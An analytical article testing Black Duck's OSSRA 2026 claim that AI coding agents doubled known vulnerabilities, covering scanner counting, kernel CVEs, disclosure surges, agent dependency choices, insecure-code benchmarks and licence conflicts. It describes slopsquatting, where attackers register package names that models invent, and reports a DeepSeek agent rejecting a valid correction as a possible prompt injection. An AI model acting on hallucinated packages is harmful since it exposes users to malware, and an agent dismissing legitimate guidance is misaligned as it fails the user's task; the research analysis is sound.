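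The first step in Black Duck's argument is right, at least in direction. Developers with coding agents produce more code, and more of it gets into the shared code. In ordinary firms the increase is probably between about 20% and 50%. The evidence that developers finish more work is weaker. An increase of 10% to 20% fits both the GitHub releases and the latest company data, but the company result is borderline.

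These figures measure increases in what developers write in a given period, but a codebase contains the work of many years. Suppose the invoicing company wrote the same amount of code each year for four years, and agents raised the amount by 44% in the fifth. If it kept all the code, its codebase would be about 9% larger than without the agents. Chen and Stratton estimated a 12% increase for the earlier assistants, which were the main AI tools for most of the time when companies were writing the audited code. With that increase in the fifth year instead, the codebase would be about 2% larger.

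If developers at the invoicing company instead wrote 741% more lines in the fifth year, as in the GitHub figures, the codebase would be about two and a half times as large. Some of the small companies in Black Duck's sample may resemble the GitHub developers more than the firms in Chen and Stratton's data. But growth on that scale was probably uncommon, because new lines often replace old ones and the average project in the audits had no more files than the year before.

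These calculations cover only the code the company writes itself. A developer who writes 9% more of that code could still double the number of libraries it uses.

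## Why the count of known vulnerabilities doubled

OSSRA 2026 counts known vulnerabilities in open-source components, so a company's own code affects the count only through the libraries it brings in. Between the last two editions, the mean count per codebase rose by 107%, from 280 to 581, while the mean number of components rose by 30%. New libraries alone could explain the doubling only if they had far more known flaws, on average, than the old ones.

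### How a scanner counts

Software composition analysis identifies each component and its version, looks them up in a database of recorded flaws, and adds up the matches. It does not examine code for new flaws. Suppose the invoicing program contains version 2.1 of font-reader, and the database lists three flaws in every version before 2.4. The scanner counts three vulnerabilities. If a chart library has brought in a second copy of the same version, and a developer has pasted a third into a folder, the scanner counts nine.

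Black Duck publishes both the total count (nine here) and the count of distinct flaws (three here), but its headline mean uses totals. The difference can be large. One of the old jQuery flaws, CVE-2020-11023, appeared 2,594 times across 28% of the codebases, an average of about ten times in each codebase that had it.

The invoicing company's count can rise when developers add components that have flaws, or more copies of components they already use. It can also rise without any change to the program, when the company stays on version 2.1 after the maintainers have released a fix, or when researchers record new flaws in that version.

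The count also depends on the database. Black Duck adds its own advisories to the public CVE records, so a scanner that used only CVE records would report fewer vulnerabilities in the same code. Three of the ten most common vulnerabilities in the audits have no CVE number in Black Duck's list, including the most common one, which is present in 35% of codebases.

### Components, flaws and copies

Black Duck's published means allow a rough breakdown of the increase. The mean number of distinct vulnerabilities per codebase rose from 154 to 237. The total number of vulnerabilities per codebase is the product of the three factors in the table, which are the number of components, distinct vulnerabilities per component, and the average number of copies of each one.

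| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components per codebase | 911 | 1,180 | 1.30 |
| Distinct vulnerabilities per component | 0.169 | 0.201 | 1.19 |
| Copies of each distinct vulnerability | 1.82 | 2.45 | 1.35 |
| Total vulnerabilities per codebase | 280 | 581 | 2.07 |

Extra copies contributed the most to the increase, slightly more than extra components. If the number of copies had stayed at 1.82, the mean number of known vulnerabilities would have risen to about 430.

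Coding assistants could have affected all three factors. They might add libraries, or add the same library in several places, and Black Duck argues that they favour popular libraries with long records of flaws. But the breakdown is only arithmetic and does not show what caused any of the factors.

This ratio is also only a rough guide, because a ratio of means gives most weight to the codebases with the most flaws. For example, a codebase might have 100 distinct flaws that occur once each, plus a large component that has 10 flaws and is present in three copies. The total is 130 and the distinct count is 110, or 1.18 copies per flaw. If researchers then record 90 more flaws in the large component, the total rises to 400 and the distinct count to 200. The average is now 2 copies per flaw, although nobody has copied anything. Some of the apparent growth in copies may therefore come from new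 disclosures.

Part of the increase probably also comes from how much each codebase includes, since the average audited codebase contained three projects in the latest edition, up from 1.7 in the previous one. If the invoicing and payroll programs both contain font-reader, which has one recorded flaw, auditors who treat them as two codebases will report a mean of one vulnerability per codebase, while auditors who treat them as one codebase will report two because they count the same flaw twice.

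Dividing by projects instead of codebases removes most of the increase. The mean rose 19%, from about 163 vulnerabilities per project in the 2025 edition to 194 in the 2026 edition. This is approximate, because some customers in the earlier year declined the vulnerability check and Black Duck does not say how many projects their codebases contained. Customers may really have submitted more programs each, in which case they did have more flaws to deal with. But the figures give little reason to think that the average project became twice as vulnerable.

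### The typical codebase and the worst ones

The median number of vulnerabilities per codebase rose 32%, from 59 to 78, much less than the mean. The number of components grew 30% and the median number of files 35%, so vulnerabilities in the typical codebase seem to have grown roughly in line with the amount of software.

The median has risen only 18% since the 2022 edition, while the mean has almost tripled from roughly 200, according to Black Duck. The median was 66 in the 2022 edition, before most developers had coding assistants, and fell to 46 in the 2024 edition, when Black Duck says the tools had become standard.

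A few very high counts account for much of this difference. The worst codebase in the latest audits had 38,998 vulnerabilities, about 7% of all those the auditors found, which adds about 41 to the mean. Half of the codebases had 78 or fewer. The median is a better guide to what a buyer can expect from an ordinary software company, but it doesn't show how serious the problem is for owners of the worst codebases.

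The share of codebases with at least one high-risk vulnerability fell from 81% to 78%, and the share with a critical one fell from 48% to 44%. Tim Mackey, who leads Black Duck's work on supply-chain risk, told Help Net Security that teams were evidently prioritizing the worst problems (*Open-source security debt grows across commercial software*).

That may be right, but falls of three or four points could easily be due to chance in samples of this size, particularly when many codebases come from the same seller. On the other hand, a codebase with more projects is more likely to contain at least one serious flaw, so larger codebases should have raised these shares. Whatever their cause, the falls do not fit the idea that AI-assisted development is filling most products with dangerous components.

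### The Linux kernel

One large change in the records was unrelated to how companies write software. Linux, which runs on most servers and many devices, is an open-source kernel, the core of an operating system that controls the hardware and runs other programs. Its developers became a CVE Numbering Authority in early 2024. Black Duck reports 290 kernel CVEs in 2023 and over 3,500 in 2024.

The Linux kernel developers had long avoided CVE numbers. According to Heise's *Linux*, they began assigning the numbers themselves because outsiders were increasingly obtaining them for questionable kernel flaws. The new team issued its first eight on 20 February 2024 (Coopersmith, 2024, *CVEs issued by the Linux kernel CNA*) and warned from the start that there would be many more.

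The high count follows from the team's policy. Almost any kernel bug might give an attacker a way in, and when developers fix one, often nobody can tell whether it was exploitable. The Linux kernel documentation's page *CVEs* describes the team as "overly cautious" and says it gives a CVE number to any bug fix it identifies as a possible security issue. The team normally assigns the number only once the fix is in a stable version, so a kernel CVE usually records a bug that has already been fixed and may not have been exploitable.

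In its first months, the kernel CVE team also assigned numbers to flaws that developers had patched in earlier years. Heise counted about 3,375 CVE numbers since February and reported that the team had withdrawn around a hundred of them after objections. Many outsiders and some kernel developers considered many of the others unjustified too. Jones (2024), a member of the team, wrote *How kernel CVE numbers are assigned* to explain the team's rules, which he thought were poorly understood.

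Most of these entries will not matter to a given product. The kernel's source code includes drivers for many kinds of hardware, and any one system uses only a small part of it. For example, if a card reader runs Linux, a scanner that relies on the version number will list flaws in drivers for graphics cards the device lacks. The kernel team leaves it to users to work out which entries apply to them, because it does not know which parts they use.

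According to Black Duck, the change added hundreds of vulnerabilities to every codebase with kernel dependencies, even though the code itself had not changed. Black Duck does not say how many codebases were affected, but a small number would be enough to raise the mean. The mean count of distinct vulnerabilities rose by 83. If new kernel entries added 500 to each affected codebase, 17% of codebases would account for the whole increase, and if they added 2,000, 4% would. Multiple copies of the kernel in a codebase would then multiply the effect on the total count.

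Business software, the largest group in the audits, normally runs on a kernel supplied by someone else, so the share of codebases affected may well be small. The earlier mean of 280 must also include part of the effect, because the auditors examined that code during 2024, when the kernel team was already issuing CVE numbers. The kernel could plausibly explain some of the gap between the mean and the median, but it cannot explain much of the rise in the median, since most codebases probably do not contain it.

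### Old components

Newly disclosed vulnerabilities add most to the count when companies keep old versions of components. Only 7% of the audited components were the latest version, and 41% were at least ten versions behind. Two thirds of the components were more than two years old.

Black Duck also reports that 93% of codebases contained a component with no development activity for two years. A single such component is enough to include a codebase in that figure, so it can be high even if few components are inactive. If one component in a hundred were inactive, and these were spread at random, a codebase with 300 components would have a 95% chance of containing at least one. Inactivity is not always a bad sign, since a small library that does its job may need no changes. But if someone finds a flaw in the library and nobody is left to publish a repair, the company using it must fix its own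 copy, replace the library or live with the flaw.

The aging of components explains little of the doubling. Their median age rose only from 42 to 45 months, and the share of codebases with an inactive component rose from 91% to 93%. The small increase in age is also evidence against the idea that developers were adding many new libraries in current versions, which would have lowered the median. The additional components must mostly have been old versions, whether AI assistants suggested them, developers had added them years before, or the auditors had become better at finding them.

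Old components explain how a newly recorded flaw can already be common. CVE-2025-27789 was new in 2025, and the auditors found it in 21% of codebases that year. The flawed library was probably already in those codebases when researchers recorded the flaw, although Black Duck presents the case as an example of how quickly new vulnerabilities spread.

Companies have reasons to leave old versions in place. A new version may work differently and force developers to change their own code, or it may clash with another component that needs the old one. Every update also requires testing. In a Black Duck survey, 60% of organisations released code at least daily, but they typically update components over months or years. Mackey told Help Net Security that development teams "make the decision once" and then fail to watch for updates.

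Industries with more up-to-date components do not always have a smaller share of codebases with serious vulnerabilities. Aerospace and vehicles had the highest share of components on the latest version, at 18%, compared with 4% in marketing technology. Yet 87% of aerospace and vehicle codebases had at least one high-risk or critical vulnerability, slightly more than the 83% in marketing technology. In computer hardware, where 15% of components were the latest version, the figure was 59%. These percentages may hide large differences in the number of vulnerabilities, because a codebase with one serious vulnerability counts the same as a codebase with many. Black Duck does not publish the mean number per codebase by industry.

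### The surge in disclosures in 2026

Vulnerability disclosures grew only moderately while Black Duck carried out the audits for OSSRA 2026. According to the security company Trend Micro (2026), the CVE Program recorded 48,185 vulnerabilities in 2025, up from roughly 40,000 in 2024. In mid-2026, FIRST, an association of security-response teams, forecast about 66,000 for the year.

The number passed that forecast well before the end of the year. VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). The tracking site CVE.ICU listed 97,664 the next morning, about twice its total for all of 2025. Google's researchers saw the monthly number grow from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

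Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people searching code with AI. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) lists other causes, including numbering authorities clearing their backlogs, more security advisories on GitHub, and the growing amount of software in the world. Many open-source projects are also getting sustained scrutiny for the first time. On the Linux news site LWN, a commenter called wtarreau suggested that if people are now reporting bugs faster than developers write new ones, the surge may be clearing a long backlog of bugs and could eventually subside. Another reader, rgmoore (2026), agreed in *Significant raise of reports*.

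Attackers exploit only a small proportion of the flaws, about 1.4% according to VulnCheck. VulnCheck says this proportion has stayed stable, which would mean that the number of exploited flaws has grown along with the total. By November it had listed 1,363 exploited flaws for the year.

Other figures show that growth less clearly. In August, VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity said on the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of exploited flaws was not growing from year to year. The Next Web reported that attackers had exploited roughly 200 CVEs within 31 days of publication, compared with 194 in 2025. Google counts far fewer flaws as exploited, but its count rose from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026.

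Companies also have less time to react. According to VulnCheck, the median time between a flaw's publication and its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Companies now have to search a much longer list more quickly to find the few flaws that attackers will use, although the doubled count does not mean that the average flaw is more dangerous.

Many of the flaws AI has found are not yet in the public count. In April Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model so they can look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source maintainers and keeps a public record of them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) attributes 442 CVEs to Anthropic, only about 0.5% of the year's total, so most of the surge came from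 other people's searches.

VulnCheck harshly criticizes the repairs. By 2 November, Anthropic had listed 37,966 findings and marked 217 as fixed. But most of the findings were only candidates. Outside reviewers had checked 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid*, 2026). Anthropic had marked 5,087 as disclosed. Cornelißen (2026) compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's figures in *Glasswing* and concluded that only part of the criticism holds.

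It is fairer to measure the 217 repairs as a share of the 5,087 disclosed findings, which is 4%. By the end of the month, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) put the number of confirmed patches at 629, or 12%. That would still leave maintainers with thousands of reports to deal with.

Some reports will never become CVEs. Anthropic also offers maintainers OSS Scanner, a free service that sends them findings no human has reviewed. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of the 34 published reports from the service did not describe vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had not yet assessed the other nine.

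More of the backlog will soon become public. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the usual wait before publication from 90 days to 30 for high-risk and critical flaws, and to 45 for others, starting with reports Anthropic makes in January 2027. Anthropic argues that secrecy no longer protects users for long because a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. It will also publish serious flaws that are already past the old deadline, after giving maintainers another 30 days. If a maintainer misses the deadline, the flaw will be public before a fixed version is available.

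Later audits would therefore find more vulnerabilities even in unchanged code. Suppose the invoicing company had its program audited in October 2025 and again in November 2026 without changing it. In the first audit, its three copies of font-reader counted as nine vulnerabilities. If researchers using AI have since recorded four more flaws in version 2.1, the same copies count as 21 in the second. AI has raised the total even if the company's developers have never used a coding assistant.

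The timing argument will be even weaker in future editions, because AI tools for writing code and AI tools for finding flaws are spreading at the same time. Black Duck could separate the two effects by checking each year's audited components against both the current database and the previous year's. The difference between the two counts would measure how many vulnerabilities came from new records alone.

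## How coding assistants choose libraries and write insecure code

Black Duck describes how an assistant might fill a product with flawed components. A developer who asks for code to read dates may get a block that imports a JavaScript date library, such as moment.js, date-fns or dayjs. The assistant tends to pick a library that was common in its training data, whether or not anyone still maintains it. Because the import is one line of the generated block, the developer often accepts it without considering whether the project needs the library.

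Researchers can test parts of this argument because coding agents leave many public pull requests on GitHub.

### How often agents add libraries

*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) examined 26,760 pull requests by five coding agents. The agents imported a library in 29.5% of them but added a new dependency in only 1.3%. The figures differ because code can import a library that the project already has. If the invoicing program already contains pdf-writer, an agent that writes a second PDF button will import pdf-writer again without adding a component.

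The agents also used a wider range of libraries than Black Duck's argument suggests, importing 3,988 different external ones. Earlier tests of language models outside agents had found much narrower preferences. The most common new dependencies were mostly tools for testing and development, which companies do not normally ship to customers.

The agents specified a version for 75% of new dependencies. Twist and Zhang count this as good practice, but the version may be old, whereas a package manager normally installs the newest version when none is specified.

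Even a rate of 1.3% can add many components, because those pull requests proposed about six new dependencies each. If agents opened 1,000 pull requests a year at the invoicing company, they would propose about 80 new direct dependencies at the study's rates, and the company would accept about 46. If 64% of components are transitive, as in Black Duck's audits, the program would gain up to 130 components in all. That is about half the latest annual rise in the OSSRA mean, though people doing the same work would have added libraries too.

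The rate is uncertain. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, found about 24,000 additions in 33,596 pull requests from the same public collection, nine times as many per pull request. They covered more programming languages, but that probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

### Versions with known flaws

Singla and colleagues also checked whether each version that an agent added or updated to had a publicly known flaw at the time, and did the same for pull requests by people. The last row of the table is calculated from their figures.

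| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 6,618 |
| Dependencies added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Versions with known flaws | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Fixes of known flaws | 826 | 1,975 |
| Fixes minus flawed versions | −98 | +1,316 |
| Flawed versions per 100 pull requests | 2.8 | 10.0 |

When agents changed a dependency, they chose a flawed version 50% more often than people did. A fixed version was already available for 87% of the agents' flawed choices and 83% of people's. The agents' flawed choices were also harder to repair, because 37% required moving to a new major version, which may work differently, compared with 13% of people's. One would expect this if models repeat old versions from their training data.

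But agents changed far fewer dependencies per pull request, so they introduced fewer flawed versions in each one. The large difference in the net figures comes mostly from people's repairs. Singla and colleagues do not know whether agents and people had similar tasks, and developers may have chosen to update flawed libraries themselves.

The 924 flawed versions together had about 2,400 known flaws, or 0.06 per dependency the agents added or updated. Black Duck's latest audits averaged 0.20 per component. The comparison is rough because the databases differ and the audits include transitive dependencies. Still, it suggests that many of the flaws in an audit became known after someone had chosen the component.

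According to *Study warns AI software recommendations hide growing risk* (Mitchell, 2026), the software-security company CleanStart reported a much worse result, with only 20% of tested AI recommendations both valid and free of known vulnerabilities. CleanStart also reported that giving models live registry data cut high-risk and critical recommendations by about 70%. It compiled its report from other people's research, and the article does not identify the tests behind either number. The 20% figure is hard to reconcile with what agents did in actual pull requests.

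### Outdated versions and a registry check

A model's training data ends at some date, so a library version it recalls may be years old. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026), a paper from the Swedish university KTH, tested how often agents use such versions. Its 60 tasks, ten for each of six package systems, asked for a feature without mentioning a library. One task was to set up a Python project for heavy array calculations, for which an agent might use the library NumPy. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each attempted every task three times.

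The agent declared no library in about a fifth of the runs, which is some evidence that assistants don't add one whenever they can. The table shows how many of the remaining runs declared an outdated version, meaning one that excluded the latest release.

| Package system | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
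| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

GitHub Actions is a service that runs jobs, such as automatic tests, when a project's code changes. Developers use a settings file to list the ready-made steps they want, and no package manager command fills in the newest versions. Both agents therefore wrote version numbers from memory, such as version 4 of a common step whose latest release was 7.0.1.

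For npm and PyPI, the agents mostly used commands such as "npm install" and "uv add", which look up the latest release, so the version did not depend on the model's training data. The npm result is weak, though, because the agents completed most npm tasks without a library.

With Maven, the outcome depended on whether the agent looked up versions in the online registry. Opus did so in 24 of 30 runs and DeepSeek in only 14, mostly for a single framework.

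Excluding GitHub Actions greatly lowers the rates of outdated versions, to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. GitHub Actions steps run while a company builds and tests a program, and they usually do not become part of what customers receive.

Sharma and colleagues then repeated the tasks with YUL, a program that looks up each library in its registry when an agent tries to change a manifest. If the version is outdated or the library does not exist, YUL blocks the change and returns the correction needed, and the agent tries again. The agents first wrote an outdated version in 42 runs with Opus and 54 with DeepSeek, the same numbers as before. Of those runs, 39 with Opus (93%) and 52 with DeepSeek (96%) ended on the latest release.

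The two DeepSeek failures occurred because the model treated the correction as unreliable. In one case it reasoned that version 7 did not exist and that the message might be a prompt injection, text planted to manipulate an AI. The experiment did not test simply telling the agents to use the latest versions, so it does not show how much YUL improves on that instruction.

An outdated dependency is not necessarily vulnerable, since a newer release may only add features, and the researchers did not count known flaws in the versions the agents chose. They cite a 2015 study in which systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security issues, but the owners of those systems may have neglected them in other ways too. Some of the old versions were also deliberate choices, such as the old release of the Kotlin language that both agents usually chose for a project that had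 to run on Java 7.

The newest release of a library can even be less safe than an older one, because attackers who take over a library publish their code as an update. So some projects wait several days before installing updates. A tool that requires the latest release removes that delay.

### Invented package names

Coding assistants sometimes name libraries that do not exist. A model might write "pdf-font-tools" because the name resembles those of real libraries. The package manager would normally report an error, but anyone with an email address can register an unused name on npm or PyPI, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload.

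An attacker can therefore ask a model thousands of programming questions, collect the nonexistent package names in its answers and upload malicious code under one of them. If an assistant later recommends pdf-font-tools to the invoicing company, the installation succeeds and the attacker's code runs on the developer's computer. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

The original large study, by Spracklen and colleagues, tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024 on 576,000 code samples. Invented names made up 5.2% of the packages mentioned by commercial models and 21.7% of those mentioned by open-source models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The rates were 3.6% to 5.0%, and the only open model, DeepSeek V3.2, did not do much worse than the others. The five models had 104 invented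 names in common, so an attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' assistants.

The rate can be overstated because, in Python, the name in an import statement can differ from the name of the package that provides it, so correct code can appear to refer to a missing package. When Churilov allowed for this and checked names against the live registries in November 2026, every model's rate was about a fifth lower than in earlier versions of the paper.

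About six months after the tests, people had registered 25 of 2,282 package names that the models had invented, or 1.1%. At least one of the new packages contained malware, while others may belong to researchers or people trying to block attacks. The list of names that all the models invented had accidentally been online during those months. People did not register those names more often than the others, although the sample was too small to detect anything but a large effect. The models also recommended at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found and removed malware.

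Churilov tested models that answered questions and did not test agents. An agent that tries to install a package that doesn't exist sees the error and can choose another, so agents probably leave fewer invented package names in finished code. This doesn't protect them once an attacker has registered the name, because the install then succeeds.

A simple registry check has the same weakness. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the package names that small models invented when running on developers' own machines already existed on PyPI, as poor-quality packages or imitations of real ones. YUL would accept such a package if the agent requested its latest version.

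### Malicious packages

Slopsquatting is one of several ways to get malicious code into a registry. Attackers created 66% of the malicious packages that Black Duck identified, and gave many of them names resembling those of popular libraries or matching those of companies' private ones. The other 34% were legitimate packages that attackers had hijacked, often by taking over a maintainer's account.

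A hijacked package can deliver malware to a developer who chose it after a long review just as easily as to one who accepted an assistant's recommendation. In the Shai-Hulud attack of September 2025, attackers tricked maintainers of npm packages into giving up access to their accounts, then published infected updates. The malware stole passwords and access keys from the computers it reached and used them to infect other packages that the victims maintained. The first wave affected over 500 packages, and a second in November affected nearly 800.

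The two percentages count packages rather than victims, and a hijacked popular library can reach far more companies than an obscure imitation. Totals also depend on what counts as malicious. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages* describes a count in which 56% of packages were "repository abuse", such as spam links, and another 28% were potentially unwanted programs, including empty packages. Most malicious packages never receive a CVE number, so a scanner that relies only on CVE records would miss them.

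### Flaws in the code assistants write

OSSRA 2026 does not count flaws in a company's own code, including code an assistant wrote. If an assistant writes its own PDF export instead of adding pdf-writer, the invoicing company's count of known vulnerabilities falls, even if the new code is less secure. But if pdf-writer's maintainers accept a flawed change from an agent, the flaw may later receive a CVE number, which would raise the count of every company that uses the affected version.

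Veracode, an American company that sells security-testing tools, runs the best-known test of AI-written code. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks in Java, JavaScript, C# and Python. In each, the model completes a function from a comment that describes what it should do but does not mention security. The function can work in a secure or an insecure way, and Veracode's own scanner checks the result for one of four flaws:

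- SQL injection, in which a user's input can change a command to the database
- weak encryption
- cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another user's browser
- log injection, in which an attacker can forge entries in the program's records

Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports an average pass rate of 56% across the more than 100 models tested so far. That average is slow to change because it includes so many old models, but the latest group of 11 did little better. Six of them scored between 50% and 53%, and the best, GPT-5.5, reached 68%. Models designed for coding wrote no more secure code than general ones. Models that reason before answering did somewhat better, scoring 56% against 51% for those that don't.

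Veracode chose tasks that offer an opportunity for a particular flaw, which most ordinary functions do not, so the average does not mean that 44% of AI-written code is vulnerable. The result also depends on the mix of flaws tested. In the spring tests, models passed 82% of the tasks on SQL injection and 86% of those on encryption, but only 15% on cross-site scripting and 13% on log injection. If Veracode had tested only the first two, it would have reported a pass rate of about 84%.

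Each task also covers a single function, while a real program might make the input safe elsewhere. No people attempted the tasks for comparison, and the models lacked the tools an agent can use to test and correct its code.

Veracode has an interest in a bad result, since it sells tools for repairing AI-written code and blocking dangerous packages, and recommends in the press release that companies buy them. The test is still useful for comparing models because it uses the same tasks and scanner for all of them.

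### Tests with coding agents

Agents also perform poorly when researchers choose difficult cases. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) collected 150 real vulnerabilities, mostly from public CVE records. They removed the code around each one and asked six agents to rewrite it from a description that did not mention security. The removed code ranged from a function to a large part of the project, which made 450 tasks. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked and whether an actual attack succeeded against it.

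The agents produced working code in 74% to 91% of tasks, but code that was both working and secure in only 16% to 25%. Claude Fable 5 had the best result. Agents did best with memory errors, which programmers can often prevent with a local check. They did worst, succeeding in less than 1% of attempts, when security depended on a rule the description left out, such as which data the program must keep private.

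These rates can't be generalized to ordinary work, because Wu and colleagues drew most of the cases from the hardest available. They also don't show that agents are worse than people. Each case exists because the project's original code contained the flaw, so its developers would have scored zero by the same standard. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose Qwen model was used to help prepare the tasks and was also tested, ranking in the middle of the group.

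Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised the share of working and secure solutions from 25% to 46% for GPT-5.6 Sol and by about 16 points for two other agents, but by only one point for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Some of the failures therefore come from what the user asks for, though most solutions remained insecure even with the reminder.

The code already in a project also affects how secure an agent's new code is. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave agents identical tasks in two versions of the same project, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere was secure. In 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects, the share of secure solutions was on average 35 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 91% to 42%.

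The effect was much smaller when the agents did not need the other code. In 96 tasks to write a new web application next to unrelated ones, insecure neighbours lowered the share of correct and secure solutions by 3.4 percentage points and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4, compared with having no neighbours.

The agents often had the knowledge to avoid these flaws. When Sun and colleagues had the agents review their own insecure C and C++ solutions, the agents identified the flaw in about 70% of cases. When asked to explain the code, they attributed it to an example elsewhere in the project in 76% of cases. Warnings about copying bugs helped but did not solve the problem. At the invoicing company, an agent that finds an old export function with a missing check may omit the check from each new one. Repairing the old function could also protect later code.

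Both studies tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and its success rate without any reminder ranged from 25% to 91%. The tasks and surrounding code can evidently affect results more than the differences between leading models do. Neither study can show how often agents write vulnerable code in everyday work.

The problem looks milder in public code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study by Schreiber and Tippe, who found a detectable flaw in 12.1% of 7,703 GitHub files attributed to AI tools. Python files had the highest rate, although Python was the safest of the four languages in Veracode's tests. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined agents' pull requests that drew no discussion and found that 98.5% did not change the number of security flaws in the project.

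Many pull requests probably never touch anything sensitive. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined 675 AI-generated ones that concerned security. The most common new weakness was a badly designed text-search pattern that can take so long to process certain input that the program stops responding. A scanner can recognise such a pattern from the code alone. It is much less likely to detect that an invoicing program shows one customer another customer's invoices, because the code may not specify who is allowed to see them.

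## How licence conflicts arise and why more were found

A component can be secure, current and well maintained and still have licence terms that the company using it cannot meet. Black Duck found licence conflicts in 68% of codebases in OSSRA 2026, up from 56% in the previous edition.

### How the auditors find a conflict

Black Duck's scanning software treats a licence as a list of terms that permit, require or forbid something. According to the product manual page *About license conflicts*, two licences conflict when one requires what the other forbids. For example, the GPL requires a company that distributes a program to share its source code, while the licence of a closed product may forbid sharing it.

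According to Black Duck's *Managing project license conflicts*, the software compares each component's licence with the licence the company has declared for the whole product. A clash between the two licences is a declared conflict. A component conflict is a clash between the licences of two open-source components in the same product. Synopsys, which previously owned the audit business, told customers that component conflicts are generally less serious.

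The auditors also try to find out how the product uses each component, because the same licence can be harmless in one program and a problem in another. They sort the components into conflicts, cases that need legal research and components that are safe to use, according to Security Boulevard's *Sorting through open source license risks* (2019). The auditors are not lawyers, and they leave the final decision to the customer's counsel.

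### Common kinds of conflict

The best-known conflict is a GPL library in a closed product, such as font-reader in the invoicing program. Two versions of the GPL can also conflict. If font-reader is under "GPL version 2 only" and the company adds a spell-checker under version 3, each licence requires the combined program to be under its own version. The company could not distribute the two as one program, even if it released all its code. If font-reader were under "version 2 or later", the company could choose version 3 and resolve the conflict.

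Even a permissive licence can conflict with another licence. Under Apache 2.0, anyone who files a patent suit over the software loses the patent rights the licence granted. The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, considers this an extra restriction that GPL version 2 does not allow, so pdf-writer and font-reader conflict if the first is under Apache 2.0 and the second is under GPL version 2 only. GPL version 3 removed this obstacle. As Black Duck notes, Apache code can go into a GPL version 3 project, though GPL version 3 code cannot go into an Apache project.

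Some code has no licence at all. A developer at the invoicing company might copy a date converter from a stranger's website into the product. Its author has given nobody permission to use it, so the auditors label it "not licensed" and, according to Synopsys, count it as a declared conflict that affects the whole product.

In OSSRA 2026, Black Duck detected no licence for 8% of components. Another 11% had custom or modified licences, which a lawyer has to read one by one. The standard example is the JSON licence, which is the MIT licence with an added condition that people use the software "for good, not evil".

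Eight percent of the average codebase's 1,180 components is about 94. If Black Duck still counts every unlicensed component as a conflict, these could account for most of the mean of 104 conflicts per codebase. But the median is only 8, so a typical codebase must have far fewer than 94 unlicensed components that count as conflicts. Either a few large codebases contain most of the unlicensed components, or the auditors later find many of the licences that the software could not identify.

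The most common conflict in recent company sales comes from code posted on Stack Overflow. The site puts everything its users post under the Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike licence, which, like the GPL, requires derived works to carry the same terms. Creative Commons advises against using its licences for software. Black Duck found conflicts with version 3.0 of the ShareAlike licence in 54% of the deals it audited for OSSRA 2026. Two years earlier, versions 3.0 and 4.0 together caused 33% of all the conflicts the auditors found.

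### When a conflict is a breach

A conflict in an audit report is a breach only if the company uses the component in a way its licence does not allow. The GPL's duty to share source code begins when a company distributes the program. If the invoicing company sells a program that customers install on their own computers, it distributes font-reader along with it. If customers use the program online and the code never leaves the company's servers, the GPL does not require the company to share anything. (The AGPL, a variant of the GPL, also covers programs that people use over a network.)

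Business software, including online programs, is the largest group in the OSSRA 2026 sample, so this distinction could affect many of the conflicts. The auditors try to account for it, but Black Duck does not publish how many of the conflicts involve distributed code.

Sellers also upload tools that never reach a customer. Synopsys says one of the most common ways to resolve a conflict is for the seller to explain that the component belongs to an internal debugging tool.

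Whether a licence conflict arises can also depend on how developers link a library to a program. Static linking copies the library into the finished program, while dynamic linking keeps it in a separate file that the program loads when it runs. The LGPL gives customers the right to replace the library with a modified version, which is easy if it is a separate file. If the invoicing company had statically linked an LGPL version of font-reader, it could switch to dynamic linking, which often resolves such conflicts and is one of the remedies Synopsys lists. Nearly half of the audited codebases contain LGPL components.

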